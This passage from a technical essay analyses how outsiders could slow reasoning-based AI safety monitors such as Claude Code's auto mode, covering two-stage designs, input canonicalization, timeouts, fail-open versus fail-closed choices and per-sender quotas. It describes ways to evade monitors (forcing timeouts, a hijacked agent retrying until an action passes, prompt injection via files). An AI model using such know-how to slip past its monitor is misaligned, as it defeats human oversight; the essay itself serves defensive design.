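An input that the cheap check flags costs

c₁ + c₂,

and this is the worst case, however small q is.

Suppose the first check takes 1 unit of compute and the reasoning check takes 50, and q is 0.085, as in auto mode's test on harmless actions. The average is then 1 + 0.085 × 50 = 5.25 units per input, about a tenth of what reasoning about every input would take. The worst case is a flagged input, which takes 51 units, slightly more than with reasoning alone. That is nearly ten times the average and 51 times as much as an input that passes the first check, whereas with reasoning alone every input takes about 50 units. The two-stage design therefore greatly reduces the monitor's average compute but increases its amplification.

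This matters because operators buy hardware for the average load. Suppose outsiders send one input in ten and the lightweight check flags all of them. The flagged share rises from 8.5% to 17.65%, which more than doubles the load on the reasoning stage even if each input takes the ordinary amount of reasoning. Average compute per input rises to about 9.8 units. If the outsiders' inputs also make the model reason ten times as long, the average rises to about 55 units, which is more than the monitor would use if it reasoned about every input and all of them were ordinary.

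Triggering the lightweight check may not be difficult, since designers deliberately make it oversensitive. In auto mode, 8.5% of harmless actions trigger it. Auto mode does have some protection, because the monitor receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not web pages, files or other tool results. An outsider's text can therefore reach the monitor only by first influencing the agent. Claude Code also stops and prompts the user for instructions after three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, but actions that the reasoning stage examines and then allows don't count toward that limit.

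Node.js's optional lockstep engine has a similar weakness. Patterns it doesn't support run on the backtracking engine, so the program's worst case is still exponential. A two-stage monitor is worse in one respect, because which stage runs depends on the input, and an outsider may have written that input. With a regex, the programmer normally writes the pattern and therefore decides which engine runs.

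V8's setting that switches from backtracking to the lockstep engine works in the opposite direction, ending with the bounded method. A monitor built this way would reason up to a limit and, if it reached that limit, use a classifier's verdict instead. This would bound its worst-case computation, but on inputs that reached the limit, it would be only as accurate as the classifier.

### What secret randomness would have to guarantee

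Universal hashing leaves slow inputs in existence but prevents an outsider from knowing which ones they are. In general terms, it guarantees that

E[cost(x, s)] ≤ B for every input x,

where s is the secret seed, chosen independently of x, the average is over all possible seeds, and B is close to the cost of an ordinary input. An input that is slow with one seed is fast with nearly all the others, so no input is slow on average.

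The seed also doesn't change the hash table's answers. To match this, a monitor would need secret randomness that keeps its expected computation low for every input without making its verdicts less reliable.

### Random sampling

A language model already makes a new random choice whenever it picks a token. An outsider can't predict these choices, so they might seem even better than a seed that stays the same until the program restarts.

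Sampling varies the length of the reasoning around an average that depends on the input. For the slow inputs in the *ReasoningBomb* experiments, that average was high and repeated runs stayed close to it. Rerunning a reasoning model on a slow input therefore usually gives another slow run, whereas a new seed in universal hashing almost certainly makes a slow input fast.

Sampling can also change the verdict, as it did for Na's reasoning monitor on 5% of inputs. Han and colleagues found that, after a restart, their office assistant chose a different action on 3% of inputs when it reasoned and 0.29% when it didn't. Those rates may be acceptable, but the randomness that causes them doesn't protect against slow inputs.

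### Hidden prompts

An operator could instead keep the monitor's instructions secret and reword them from time to time, treating the prompt as a seed. But prompts are harder to keep secret than random numbers, and a different prompt may not change which inputs are slow to process.

OpenAI tested how well its gpt-oss-safeguard models resist revealing their instructions to users. The larger model scored 0.993 out of 1, and the smaller one 0.867. OpenAI ran these tests in chat, which isn't the models' intended use, so a monitor that returns only a verdict could score higher or lower. Operators may also have good reasons to publish their monitor's rules. Any Claude Code user can print auto mode's default rules with one command, and Anthropic encourages people to start from them when writing their own.

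Even a perfectly kept secret helps only if changing it also changes which inputs are slow. A new seed for a universal hash function rearranges all the keys, but a new prompt for a monitor leaves the model itself unchanged. Text prepared to slow down one company's model also slowed down other companies' models, so giving the same model different instructions would probably provide little protection.

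New wording can also change a monitor's verdicts, whereas a hash table must return the same answers whatever its seed. *LPG* tested four monitors by shuffling the list of rules in the prompt, which doesn't change its meaning. The average consistency of their verdicts across different orders ranged from 66% for GuardReasoner-3B to 89% for Qwen3-4B with reasoning. DynaGuard's accuracy fell from 81.7% to 74.2%.

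### Random choice of model

A monitor could also pick one of several models at random for each input. This is closer to universal hashing, because the models are different functions, and an input that is slow for one may be fast for another.

How much it helps depends on how well slow inputs transfer. Suppose there are k models with similar ordinary costs, and an input has an amplification of A on one of them and 1 on the rest. The expected amplification is then

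(A + k − 1)/k.

To reduce an amplification of 50 to an expected 2, the operator would need 49 models that share no slow inputs. A hash table can choose from billions of functions by storing only two numbers, but each additional language model takes up memory and needs testing.

The transfer results also fall far short of this ideal. For the text that Kumar and colleagues prepared with o1, choosing at random among their three models would lower the expected amplification only from 18.1 to about 12, which is still far too high for a monitor with a tight deadline.

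Choosing a model at random would also be less accurate than always using the best one, unless all the models were equally good. On 1,215 permission requests from public sources, Jing and colleagues measured an accuracy of 99.1% for Qwen3.5-27B, 84.2% for gpt-oss-safeguard and 69.4% for Qwen3.5-9B. A random choice among them would average 84.2%. A third of the forbidden requests would go to the weakest model, which approved 261 of the 448 forbidden requests it judged. Requiring several models to agree doesn't solve the problem, because each model adds running costs and false alarms. Adding gpt-oss-safeguard after Qwen3.5-27B prevented one incorrect approval but blocked 171 legitimate requests.

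### Could anyone prove such a guarantee?

None of these three methods has a bound that holds for every input. Carter and Wegman could prove theirs because their hash function is a line of arithmetic, which let them count exactly how many seeds make two keys collide. Nobody has a comparable description of how a language model's reasoning length depends on its input, so the same kind of count can't be done. The monitors with a firm limit on their work, such as LeanGuard and LPG, get it from their structure and need no secret.

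A randomized monitor doesn't strictly need a proof, since programmers trust SipHash without one. It could earn similar trust if researchers attacked it for years and couldn't increase the average amount of computation it uses. So far, though, they have increased that average for nearly every reasoning model they have tried, even though these models sample their outputs randomly.

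## What can input canonicalization do for a monitor?

Unlike bounded algorithms and secret seeds, which change the program, canonicalization changes the input. It rewrites equivalent inputs into one standard form before the program reads them. Canonicalization and similar cleaning can limit how much text a reasoning monitor reads and how much of that text comes from outsiders. They don't limit how long the monitor reasons, because no known standard form for ordinary language would do that.

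### What canonicalization means

The designer first decides which inputs count as equivalent. A function c then canonicalizes them if, for all inputs x and y,

c(x) is equivalent to x, and

c(x) = c(y) whenever x and y are equivalent.

Applying c a second time therefore changes nothing. Since c(x) is equivalent to x, the second condition gives c(c(x)) = c(x). Mathematicians call this property idempotence.

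For example, a program can turn both "5 March 2026" and "March 5, 2026" into 2026-03-05 and leave 2026-03-05 unchanged. The date 03/05/2026 is harder, because Americans read it as March 5 and the British read it as 3 May. The designer has to choose a reading or reject the date.

Programmers often use "sanitization" for canonicalization and for other operations such as validation, truncation and filtering. Validation accepts or rejects an input without changing it. Truncation cuts an input off at a set length. Like canonicalization, truncation changes nothing further when repeated, but it can make two different texts identical, and it doesn't convert two spellings of the same date to one form. Filtering removes parts of the input, which may change the meaning of what remains.

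Canonicalization protects a program from slow inputs only if each slow input is equivalent to a fast one. It could have prevented the Stack Overflow outage by reducing 20,000 consecutive spaces to one, which would have left the regex almost nothing to search. But the number of spaces at the start of a line affects what a Python program does, so the same rule would break some of the code that people post there.

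### Standard forms for text

Unicode, the standard that numbers the characters of the world's writing systems, often allows several encodings of the same text. The letter é can be a single character or an e followed by a separate accent. A program that compares the two versions directly finds no match, so a monitor with a list of forbidden words can miss a word that is encoded differently from its entry on the list.

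The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) defines four standard forms. To produce one, a program splits composite characters into their parts and sorts the accents on each letter into a fixed order. For two of the forms, it then rejoins the parts where it can.

The conservative form, NFC, merges only sequences that should always look and behave the same. NFKC also merges characters that differ in appearance, such as wide and narrow versions of a letter. NFKC turns a superscript 5 into an ordinary 5, so a dose of 10⁵ units becomes 105 units. The Unicode Consortium warns against applying NFKC blindly to arbitrary text because it may remove distinctions that affect meaning.

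Joining two normalized texts can produce text that is not normalized, because an accent at the start of the second can combine with the last letter of the first. A monitor's prompt typically joins a policy, a request and perhaps a document, so the program that builds the prompt should also normalize the text around each join.

None of the four Unicode normalization forms changes text that consists only of unaccented Latin letters, digits and common punctuation. A plain English question that makes a model write 20,000 reasoning tokens therefore reaches the model unchanged.

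### Standard forms for network traffic

Intrusion detectors had a similar problem with ambiguous traffic. Messages travel across a network in packets, and two packets may be labeled as the same part of a message but contain different data. Some computers keep the first version and others keep the second. A detector that only watches the traffic can't determine which version the receiving computer will use.

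*Network Intrusion Detection* (Handley, Paxson and Kreibich, 2001) gives an example in which each of four letters has two candidates. There are 16 possible texts, including "nice" and "root", the name of the most powerful account on a Unix system. A detector could track every possible text separately, but each further ambiguous letter would double its work, just as each extra letter doubles a backtracking regex engine's work in the worst case.

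They proposed a normalizer, a device that all incoming traffic must pass through. It can keep the first version of each letter and replace any later, conflicting version with it, so only one text remains. They went through the packet format field by field and found more than 70 such normalizations across several network protocols. They recommended normalizing everything a device can normalize correctly, even without a known attack, because this may stop attacks nobody has thought of.

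Some normalizations break legitimate uses. Each packet carries a limit on how many network hops it may make, and a packet with a low limit may pass the detector but never reach its destination. The normalizer can raise the limit, but this breaks traceroute, a diagnostic tool that maps a route by sending packets with low limits. Handley and colleagues left such decisions to each site. They also described an ambiguity that no normalizer can remove.

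The normalizer works because the detector and the receiving computer get the same cleaned traffic. An AI monitor and the agent it monitors must likewise get the same cleaned text. If the monitor cleans its own copy of a document while the agent reads the original, the monitor evaluates text that the agent never received.

Because all traffic must pass through a normalizer, it can also fail closed under attack, whereas a detector that only watches traffic fails open when it runs out of memory. Overloading the normalizer's processor slows traffic down but doesn't let ambiguous packets through.

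### When cleaning is the slow step

A cleaning step runs on untrusted input before anything else has checked it, so its own worst-case running time matters. In June 2026, Ulbrych (2026), in *[CVE-2026-3276] Potential DoS via quadratic complexity in unicodedata.normalize()*, announced that all four forms of Python's Unicode normalization could take excessive processor time on long runs of accents and similar marks.

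The cause was the step that sorts the accents. According to a note on the fix from the Linux company SUSE (2026), Python used an insertion sort, which moves each item back past the earlier ones until it is in the right place. Sorting n accents this way can take n(n − 1)/2 moves, or about 50 million for 10,000 accents. An outsider can put that many accents on one letter, even though no language does.

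Python now uses a counting sort for runs of accents long enough to need it. The sort counts the accents in each of a fixed number of classes and then writes them out class by class, so the work grows linearly with the length of the run.

Django, the web framework, had repeated trouble with slow NFKC normalization on Windows. In April 2025, it fixed login and logout pages that an outsider could stall with a very large number of Unicode characters. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-64458* (2025), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's vulnerability database, describes the same problem in redirects that November. In March 2026, the problem appeared in form fields for web addresses. This time Django removed the normalization from the affected step and left later steps to validate the address. It warned developers not to rely on the old behavior in their own validators.

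Validation can be slow too. *Exploiting Input Sanitization for Regex Denial of Service* (Barlas, Du and Davis, 2022) examined 1,000 websites and 475 services with APIs. Of these, 355 published regexes they use to check input, and 17 published at least one that can be slow. The researchers then sent some of the services strings chosen to slow the regex, along with random strings of the same length, and looked for a difference of at least a second in response time.

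Six services showed such a delay. Microsoft and Amazon Web Services fixed theirs after hearing from the researchers. The method finds only regexes that companies publish, so it may miss many others. It also can't show whether a service has other protections, such as timeouts, that would keep a real attack from affecting other customers.

One large company had 13 subdomains where the researchers found no delay despite the slow regexes. Eleven of them had only regexes that need a long input to become slow, and a simple length check on the servers made these regexes harmless by rejecting the test strings.

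A monitor should check the length of its input before normalizing it, and again afterwards because normalization can make text longer. For NFC, the Unicode Consortium guarantees that text never grows to more than three times its original length. The second check should count tokens instead of characters, since one unusual character may take several tokens.

### Length limits, fixed fields and splitting

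A length limit caps n in the cost formula, the number of tokens the monitor reads. T, the number it writes, is still open.

Fixed fields restrict the input much more. Suppose a monitor approves refunds and receives one of 5 actions, 4 types of customer, 10 price ranges and 3 levels of authority. The operator can run the monitor several times on each of the 600 possible inputs in advance, have a person review the results, and store the verdicts. At run time, the program looks up the stored verdict, so no customer can make it slow.

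This works only if every field has a short list of possible values. If the form also has a box where customers explain why they want a refund, the number of possible inputs is again practically unlimited. The operator could withhold the explanation from the monitor, but it may be what shows that a request is fraudulent.

Splitting a long document works well for a classifier, which does a fixed maximum amount of work on each piece, but less well for a reasoning monitor, because every piece can trigger its own long reasoning. If an 8,000-token document becomes 16 pieces and the model writes 15,000 tokens about each, it writes 240,000 tokens. Running 16 copies of the model in parallel could reduce the delay, but the operator would still pay for every copy.

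The model may also miss harm that is visible only when the pieces are read together. For example, one page may define a harmless-looking code word and another may use it in an instruction. Overlapping the pieces helps with sentences that fall on a boundary, but not with passages several pages apart.

### What auto mode removes

Claude Code's auto mode strips tool results and the agent's own prose from the input to its two-stage monitor. That leaves the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, which are the commands and other actions the agent proposes.

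Anthropic removes the agent's prose so that the agent can't persuade the monitor to make a bad decision, for example by writing that the user has implicitly approved an action. It removes the tool results because prompt injections, which are instructions planted to hijack the agent, arrive in them. Suppose a file contains an instruction to send the project's passwords to an outside address, and the agent tries to follow it. The monitor can block this without reading the file, because the user never asked the agent to send the passwords.

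Anthropic also tested other combinations, and putting the prose and tool results back made the monitor worse at catching overeager actions. The company suspects that a shorter record is easier to read and gives the agent's own account less influence on the verdict. It doesn't report the size of the difference, and its set of real overeager actions contains only 52 cases, so a small difference could be due to chance.

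Removing even more wasn't better overall. A version that received only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things users had plainly requested.

The monitor loses useful information. If a user asks the agent to cancel a job but doesn't name it, and the agent cancels "job abc123", the monitor can't determine whether the agent found that name in a list or invented it. Anthropic accepts this loss in return for better protection against injections.

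Missing context is also a problem when the agent delegates work to a second agent. The second agent's record shows the first agent's instructions where the user's messages would normally be, so every task looks authorized. Anthropic checks the task when the first agent hands it over, then checks the second agent's actions before returning its results.

A program can remove these parts by looking only at where they came from, which takes almost no computation, and an outsider can't change the result by rewording a web page. Removing them should make it harder for outsiders to lengthen the monitor's reasoning, but Anthropic hasn't published reasoning lengths with and without the removed parts. Something still has to examine the untrusted text. In auto mode, a separate probe scans tool results and adds a warning if they look like an attempt to hijack the agent.

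A monitor that moderates posts or screens users' requests can't use this method, since the outsider's text is what it has to judge.

### Why cleaning doesn't fix the length of reasoning

An input can slow a model down without being much longer than usual. When Kumar and colleagues altered the documents in their FreshQA test, o1's input grew by less than 5%, from about 7,270 tokens to 7,600, but its reasoning grew 13-fold. A length limit strict enough to reject the altered documents would also reject many ordinary ones.

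Converting text to a standard form could help a monitor if the form kept the text's meaning and always led to short reasoning. The Unicode Consortium can define standard forms because experts can list which characters are equivalent, but nobody has such a list for sentences. "Delete the old backups" and "delete last year's backups" may mean the same thing in one company and not in another. To tell whether they do, a program would need much of the understanding that the monitor is supposed to provide.

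Commands have more precise meanings than sentences, but they are no easier to standardize. Computer scientists have proved that no program can decide, for every pair of programs, whether the two do the same thing. Auto mode instead instructs the language model to judge what an action would really do, so if the agent writes a script and then runs it, the model has to evaluate the script's contents.

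Some inputs would also be slow in any wording. Let M(y) be the monitor's cost on a text y. A perfect canonicalizer would replace each text x with the cheapest text that means the same, and the worst case would become

max over x of ( min over y equivalent to x of M(y) ).

Choosing the best version of a difficult question doesn't help if every version takes a long time to judge. General reasoning models use about 12,000 tokens on a competition mathematics problem mainly because the problem is hard, and it stays hard when reworded.

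The designer could try a broader definition of equivalence, since a monitor doesn't need a text's whole meaning. At the extreme, two texts are equivalent if they should get the same verdict, which leaves only two standard forms, one for safe texts and one for unsafe ones. The program that picks the form must then do all the monitor's work, and the computation it needs is just as hard to bound.

### Rewriting the input with a language model

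A language model can produce a rough substitute for a standard form by paraphrasing or summarizing the input. This doesn't meet the definition of canonicalization, because two texts with the same meaning will usually get different paraphrases, and paraphrasing a paraphrase usually changes it again.

Paraphrasing a document also adds delay, because the paraphrase is about as long as the original. At 50 tokens per second, a 4,000-token document takes 80 seconds to rewrite, while the example monitor's ordinary reasoning takes only 6 seconds. A 200-token summary takes 4 seconds, but it leaves out most of the document and may omit a harmful instruction that is only one sentence long. The rewriting model also reads the outsider's text directly, so an outsider can try to influence what it writes and how much.

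Kumar and colleagues tested two defenses of this kind on MuSR, the test of multi-step reasoning. One used OpenAI's GPT-4o to keep only the parts of the document relevant to the question. The other paraphrased the document. The researchers tried both on generic attack text, which doesn't depend on the document, and on text tailored to it.

| Defense | Attack text | Reasoning tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
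| None | None | 540 | 60% |
| None | Generic | 3,710 | 100% |
| Filtering | Generic | 3,030 | 0% |
| Filtering | Tailored | 450 | 30% |
| Paraphrasing | Generic | 250 | 50% |
| Paraphrasing | Tailored | 820 | 40% |

Filtering did very badly on the generic text. The model still wrote more than five times as many reasoning tokens as without an attack, and it got every answer wrong. The filter had probably kept the attack text and removed what the model needed to answer the question. On the tailored text, reasoning fell slightly below its normal length, but accuracy was half the normal level. (The paper's discussion gives 40% for this accuracy instead of the 30% in its table.)

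Paraphrasing worked better. It cut the reasoning on generic text to less than half its normal length, but accuracy fell by 10 percentage points. With tailored text, the model still wrote about 50% more than normal, and accuracy fell by 20 points. A 50% increase would be tolerable for many monitors, so although Kumar and colleagues call these defenses "largely ineffective", that seems too harsh for paraphrasing.

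But the test is weak evidence either way. Accuracy was higher under the undefended attack than without any attack, which makes little sense unless the sample was small or something else differed between the runs. There is no undefended result for the tailored text, so the table doesn't show how much the defenses reduced its effect. The token counts also leave out the text GPT-4o had to write.

These models were answering questions, so a monitor may lose more or less accuracy than they did. It could lose less if judging whether a document is safe is easier than solving a puzzle about it. But a filter that keeps only what is relevant to the user's question may discard a harmful passage because it is unrelated to that question. A filter for a monitor would have to find evidence of harm, which is most of what the monitor itself does.

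Kumar and colleagues also suggest leaving the document unchanged and choosing the model's reasoning effort from trusted text only, such as the user's question. A monitor could similarly choose its effort from the type of action, with low effort for reading a calendar and high effort for transferring money, whatever the retrieved web page contains. They haven't tested this. This approach would stop a document from moving the monitor to a higher-effort setting, but the document could still prolong the reasoning within the chosen setting.

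## What should happen when a monitor runs out of time?

Cleaning the input doesn't limit how long a reasoning monitor thinks, so an operator who uses one has to set a deadline and decide what happens when it passes. The best choice depends on how much harm the action could do, how bad a mistaken block would be, and how likely a timed-out input is to be harmful, which an attacker can change. An attacker can also keep sending inputs that each run up to the deadline, so a deadline works only if the operator also limits how much of the monitor's time each sender can use.

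### Limits on time, steps and tokens

A clock limit ends a check after a set number of seconds. It protects whoever is waiting because it covers every source of delay, including a queue or a slow network. But the outcome depends on how busy the system is. An input that takes 20 seconds on a quiet server may take 50 on a busy one, so the same input could get a verdict at one time of day and time out at another.

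A step limit caps the number of operations, such as a regex engine's attempts to find a match, that any single input can make the processor perform. A regex engine takes the same steps every time it runs the same pattern on the same text, so a programmer can reproduce a failure. But a step limit doesn't guarantee a response time, since each step takes longer on a busy machine.

A token cap is the closest equivalent for a reasoning monitor. It protects the operator's hardware and budget. At 50 tokens per second, a cap of 2,000 tokens allows 40 seconds of writing, but it doesn't limit how long the input waits for a free server. The monitor may also reach the cap on one run and finish early on the next, even with the same input.

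An operator who cares about both delay and cost needs a time limit and a token cap. A program that stops waiting for a check also has to cancel it. Otherwise the model keeps the hardware busy generating a verdict that nobody will use.

Retries can undo much of the benefit of a time limit. According to Anthropic's *Error reference*, Claude Code by default waits up to 10 minutes for a response and retries temporary failures, including timeouts, up to 10 times. Eleven attempts of 10 minutes each add up to nearly two hours. Retrying makes sense when the server is overloaded, because the load will probably ease. But if the input itself causes the delay, each retry will probably be slow too.

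### Five possible responses

When time runs out, the system can fail open, fail closed, use the verdict of a check that needs less compute, ask a person, or allow the action and finish checking it afterwards.

If the second stage of a two-stage monitor runs out of time, the monitor can fall back on the first stage's verdict, which takes less compute. The first stage has flagged every input that reaches the second, so falling back means blocking. If every reasoning check in auto mode timed out, the system would interrupt people far more often but, judging by Anthropic's tests of the first stage alone, let fewer dangerous actions through.

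Asking a person works only if the person pays attention. Claude Code's paid testers rejected only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands. An attacker who can cause timeouts can also trigger many prompts, and people probably read the fiftieth less carefully than the first.

Checking afterwards is useful when the operator can still undo the action or limit the damage. For example, a website can take down a comment a minute after it appears, but it can't recall an email it has sent.

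### When to block

Let p be the chance that a timed-out input is harmful, H the harm from allowing a harmful input, and D the harm from blocking a harmless one. Assume that correct decisions cause no harm.

If the system allows the input, it suffers H with probability p, so the expected cost is pH. If it blocks the input, it pays D with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p)D. Blocking is cheaper when

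pH > (1 − p)D,

which is the same as

p > D/(H + D).

Suppose a fraudulent payment by an agent costs $10,000 and delaying a legitimate one costs $10. The system should block timed-out payments if more than about one in a thousand is fraudulent. On a website, a bad comment might do $2 of damage and blocking a good one might cost $1, so the system should let timed-out comments through unless more than a third are bad.

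When a check finishes after the action, H shrinks to the harm done before somebody intervenes. If the bank can usually recall a fraudulent payment within the hour and the average loss falls to $50, the threshold rises from 0.1% to about 17%.

The same arithmetic shows when a person is worth asking. Suppose each decision takes $1 of a reviewer's time, and the reviewer catches a fraction r of the harmful inputs and approves all the harmless ones. The expected cost is then

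1 + (1 − r)pH.

If 1% of timed-out payments are fraudulent, allowing a timed-out payment costs $100 on average and blocking it costs $9.90. A reviewer who catches only 13.6% of the fraudulent ones, which was the catch rate of Claude Code's testers, reduces the average cost of allowing a payment to $87.40, still far more than blocking it. A trained fraud investigator would probably do much better than those testers, who were clicking through prompts in a coding tool.

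A verdict from a check that takes less compute helps by changing p, the probability that the action is harmful. Auto mode's first stage flagged 93.4% of overeager actions and 8.5% of harmless ones, so a flag multiplies the odds of harm by about 11. If one action in a thousand is harmful, a flag raises the probability to about 1.1%, and no flag lowers it to about 0.007%. With the costs in the payment example, the system should block flagged actions and allow unflagged ones. These estimates are rough because the sample of overeager actions was small.

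### Why ordinary traffic doesn't reveal p

An operator could try to measure p by collecting timed-out inputs and having people label them. In ordinary traffic, most timeouts probably come from long documents, difficult cases and busy servers, so p may be very low.

Suppose a monitor receives 10,000 inputs a day, ten of them time out, and the operator has measured p, the share of timed-out inputs that are harmful, at 0.1%. An attacker then learns that the system fails open and starts sending ten slow, harmful inputs a day. Total traffic rises by only 0.1%, but p rises to about 50%, so the operator's measurement no longer holds.

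p also depends on the system's policy. If the system fails closed, attackers gain little by making harmful inputs slow, so they may not bother. The operator then measures a low p, concludes that failing open would be safe, and switches, which makes the attack worthwhile.

An attacker who only wants to disrupt the service can push p in the other direction by sending slow inputs that delay other users' inputs. Most inputs that time out are then ordinary, and a system that fails closed blocks many legitimate actions. It helps to record which limit ran out. If an input reached the token cap, its own content or an unlucky run made it slow. If the clock ran out while it was still queued, the input didn't cause the delay, and trying it again later is reasonable. The system still shouldn't allow queued inputs unchecked, because an attacker can put a harmful input behind slow ones.

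An operator who expects attacks can treat p as the attacker's choice and compare the worst outcomes, which are H for allowing and D for blocking. The operator would then block whenever H is greater than D. This rule is stricter than the original and would block every timed-out comment in the comment example, which may be excessive for a small forum that nobody has a reason to attack.

### Limits in classic security software

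Makers of network security software have faced this choice for years and have chosen differently. Snort, a widely used intrusion detector, can limit the time it spends on each packet and stop inspecting a packet that exceeds the limit. Cisco's *Packet latency thresholding* describes this feature in the company's firewalls and warns that "uninspected packets could contain attacks". The timer measures elapsed time instead of processing time, and Snort checks it only at certain points, so inspecting a packet can take longer than the limit.

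Snort can also limit the time it spends on a group of rules. Cisco's *Rule latency thresholding* explains that when a group exceeds its time limit a set number of times in a row, Snort suspends those rules for a set period. This saves more time than abandoning packets one by one, but it also fails open more broadly, because during the suspension Snort doesn't apply those rules to anyone's packets, including those from senders who didn't cause the delay.

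The defaults have varied. According to older Snort documentation in Debian's source archive, the per-packet time limit is off unless an administrator sets one. In Cisco's products, rule updates fill in the latency settings automatically, and Cisco's *Latency-Based Performance Settings* recommends keeping those defaults. Cisco's *Regular expression limits overrides for intrusion rules* describes a similar tradeoff for regexes, in which raising the match limits could improve security but could also slow inspection considerably.

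Some web firewalls fail closed instead. ModSecurity, an open-source firewall engine, limits how many steps its regex library may take. In the forum thread *what are pcre limits*, DerfK guesses that the limit is there to keep requests from waiting too long. Another answer in the thread quotes a configuration that rejects a request whenever ModSecurity reports an internal error. Microsoft's Azure firewall has also blocked a customer's content, reporting that it had exceeded its regex limits. In *WAF error "Execution error - PCRE limits exceeded"*, G Sree Vidya (2025) told the customer that large or complex requests often cause this error.

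Forum answers are weaker evidence than official documentation, but H and D can explain the difference. When a web firewall rejects a request, one visitor sees an error page. If a device that inspects all of a company's traffic drops packets whenever it falls behind, it can interrupt many people's work, so D is much higher.

### What AI services do

Microsoft runs a content filter on the OpenAI models it sells through Azure. The filter uses classifiers to check both the user's prompt and the model's answer. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, if the filter is down or can't finish in time, the request goes through without filtering.

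The response then has the usual success code, with an error message among the filter's results. Microsoft advises developers to check for that message. Developers can then make the application fail closed by withholding any answer that comes with the error. But a program that checks only the success code will treat unfiltered text as if it had passed the filter.

Failing open may be reasonable for a chatbot that helps people write birthday cards, but it is much riskier if a program runs the model's answers as commands. Azure's filter also consists of classifiers, which outsiders can't slow down as much as they can a reasoning monitor, so its timeouts are more likely to come from outages or heavy traffic.

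Claude Code mostly fails closed. The table shows how its auto mode responds to several problems, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* and error reference.

| Problem | Response |
|---|---|
| The monitor's model is overloaded | Doesn't approve the action; suggests trying again shortly |
| The monitor's answer is unreadable | Blocks the action |
| The conversation is too long for the monitor to read | Asks the user; ends the run if it can't ask anyone |
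| A separate safety check refuses the monitor's request | Blocks the action |
| The monitor blocks 3 actions in a row, or 20 in total | Asks the user; if it can't ask anyone, skips the action and continues |
| The separate check refuses the final review of a second agent's work | Returns the work with a warning to treat it as untrusted |

Actions that don't go through the monitor, such as reading files, still work in the first four cases. This lowers D, because a blocked agent can often do other useful work while it waits.

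The last row is the only case in which Claude Code lets unreviewed material through. The monitor has checked all of the second agent's actions before they ran, which reduces the risk.

The fourth row can frustrate users. The Chinese edition of Anthropic's error reference, *錯誤參考*, explains that something earlier in the conversation has triggered the separate check, so retrying triggers it again. The user has to start a new conversation or switch to a mode that asks for approval. Auto mode doesn't switch to asking the user on its own, because these blocks don't count toward the limits of 3 and 20.

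When Anthropic first described auto mode, Claude Code ended an unattended run if the monitor kept blocking the agent. The current documentation says that the agent carries on without the blocked action. This is more convenient for someone who leaves a long job running overnight, but it gives a hijacked agent more chances to find an action that the monitor allows. In Anthropic's tests, 17% of overeager actions got past the monitor. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance, the chance that at least one of three attempts would succeed is 43%. Real attempts are not independent, since the monitor may block variations of the same action for the same reason.

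OpenAI sometimes lets its internal Safety Reasoner finish checking in the background, after the event. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) presents this as one way to cope with the time and computing power that such models need. It suits a chat, where withdrawing an answer after five seconds may prevent most of the harm. But an agent can delete a database in five seconds, and OpenAI recommends failing closed for cybersecurity agents when a review times out.

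A backlog of slow inputs makes each delayed check later still, which brings the harm in the meantime closer to H.

### Why a timeout doesn't stop repeated triggering

A timeout limits how long one slow input can occupy a monitor, but a sender can submit another as soon as the first check ends. Suppose a monitor can run ten checks at once and an ordinary check takes 6 seconds. The monitor then returns 100 verdicts a minute.

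Now suppose every check runs until it reaches a 40-second limit. Each of the monitor's ten slots handles 1.5 checks a minute, so the monitor handles 15 a minute, none of which ends in a verdict. An attacker can keep all ten slots busy by sending just one slow input every four seconds.

The timeout still helps. Without it, inputs that make the monitor write for five minutes would reduce it to two checks a minute. The 40-second limit reduces the amplification from 50 to about 7, which is still enough to cause trouble for a busy monitor.

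The monitor can fall behind well before slow inputs fill every slot. If it receives 60 ordinary inputs a minute, they occupy six slots on average. Each slow input takes 40 seconds, so the other four slots can handle six of them a minute. If seven arrive each minute, the queue grows, and ordinary inputs eventually time out while they wait.

A shorter time limit would let the monitor handle more slow inputs. With a 12-second limit, the four spare slots could handle 20 a minute. But some legitimate inputs need more than 12 seconds, and stopping early may also make the monitor less accurate.

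Wüstholz and colleagues also said that time limits in regex libraries don't address the root cause. A programmer can fix the cause by replacing the regex or the engine. Nobody has a comparable fix for a model that reasons too long, so the operator has to limit how often each sender can trigger it.

### Quotas, separate queues and charging the sender

A per-client quota limits how much of the monitor one client can use. Many services base the quota on the number of requests, which doesn't work well when some requests take much longer than others. In the example, a client who sends ten slow inputs a minute uses 400 of the 600 available seconds of slot time, or two-thirds of the monitor's capacity.

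Limiting each client's time or tokens is better. The simplest version allows each client one slot at a time. An ordinary client still gets up to ten verdicts a minute, and a hostile one cannot occupy more than a tenth of the monitor's capacity. Ten hostile accounts could still fill it, so the quota depends on the operator's ability to stop people from opening many accounts.

Providers already offer some of these controls. Anthropic limits the rate of requests for each API key, the credential that identifies a customer's program. Customers can also cap each workspace's spending, so one project can't use up the whole organization's balance.

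Separate queues keep slow inputs from delaying ordinary ones. Suppose the operator reserves eight of the ten slots for new inputs and moves any check that lasts longer than 12 seconds to the other two. With a single queue, 15 slow inputs a minute would fill all ten slots. With two queues, the slow inputs take up 180 of the 480 seconds of checking time that the first eight slots provide each minute, which leaves time for 50 ordinary checks.

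The two slow slots can finish only about four of those 15 inputs, and the rest get whatever fallback the operator has chosen. The arrangement also limits the monitor to 80 ordinary checks a minute in quiet periods, instead of 100. The server has to keep its stored results when it moves a check, or the model will have to reread the input and its own reasoning.

An operator can also separate inputs by source. For example, checks that involve text from web pages could have their own slots, so a stranger's page could delay only those checks.

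Agents that run on different models can still share a queue for their monitor. Anthropic tracks capacity separately for each model, so users of one overloaded model can switch to another. But Anthropic runs auto mode's monitor on Claude Sonnet 5 by default, whichever model the agent uses. Heavy demand for Sonnet 5 could therefore leave agents on other models running but unable to get most of their commands approved.

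The third approach is to charge for the computation, which discourages waste if the bill goes to the person who caused it. Since the system can't know in advance how long a check will take, it would have to reserve the price of the longest check allowed and refund the difference afterwards. This works for customers who submit their own text.

It fails when the text that slows the monitor comes from a web page or a shared document. Whoever wrote the page has no account with the operator, so the reader pays. On Enterprise plans and accounts that use the Claude API, for example, auto mode's checks count toward the customer's token usage.

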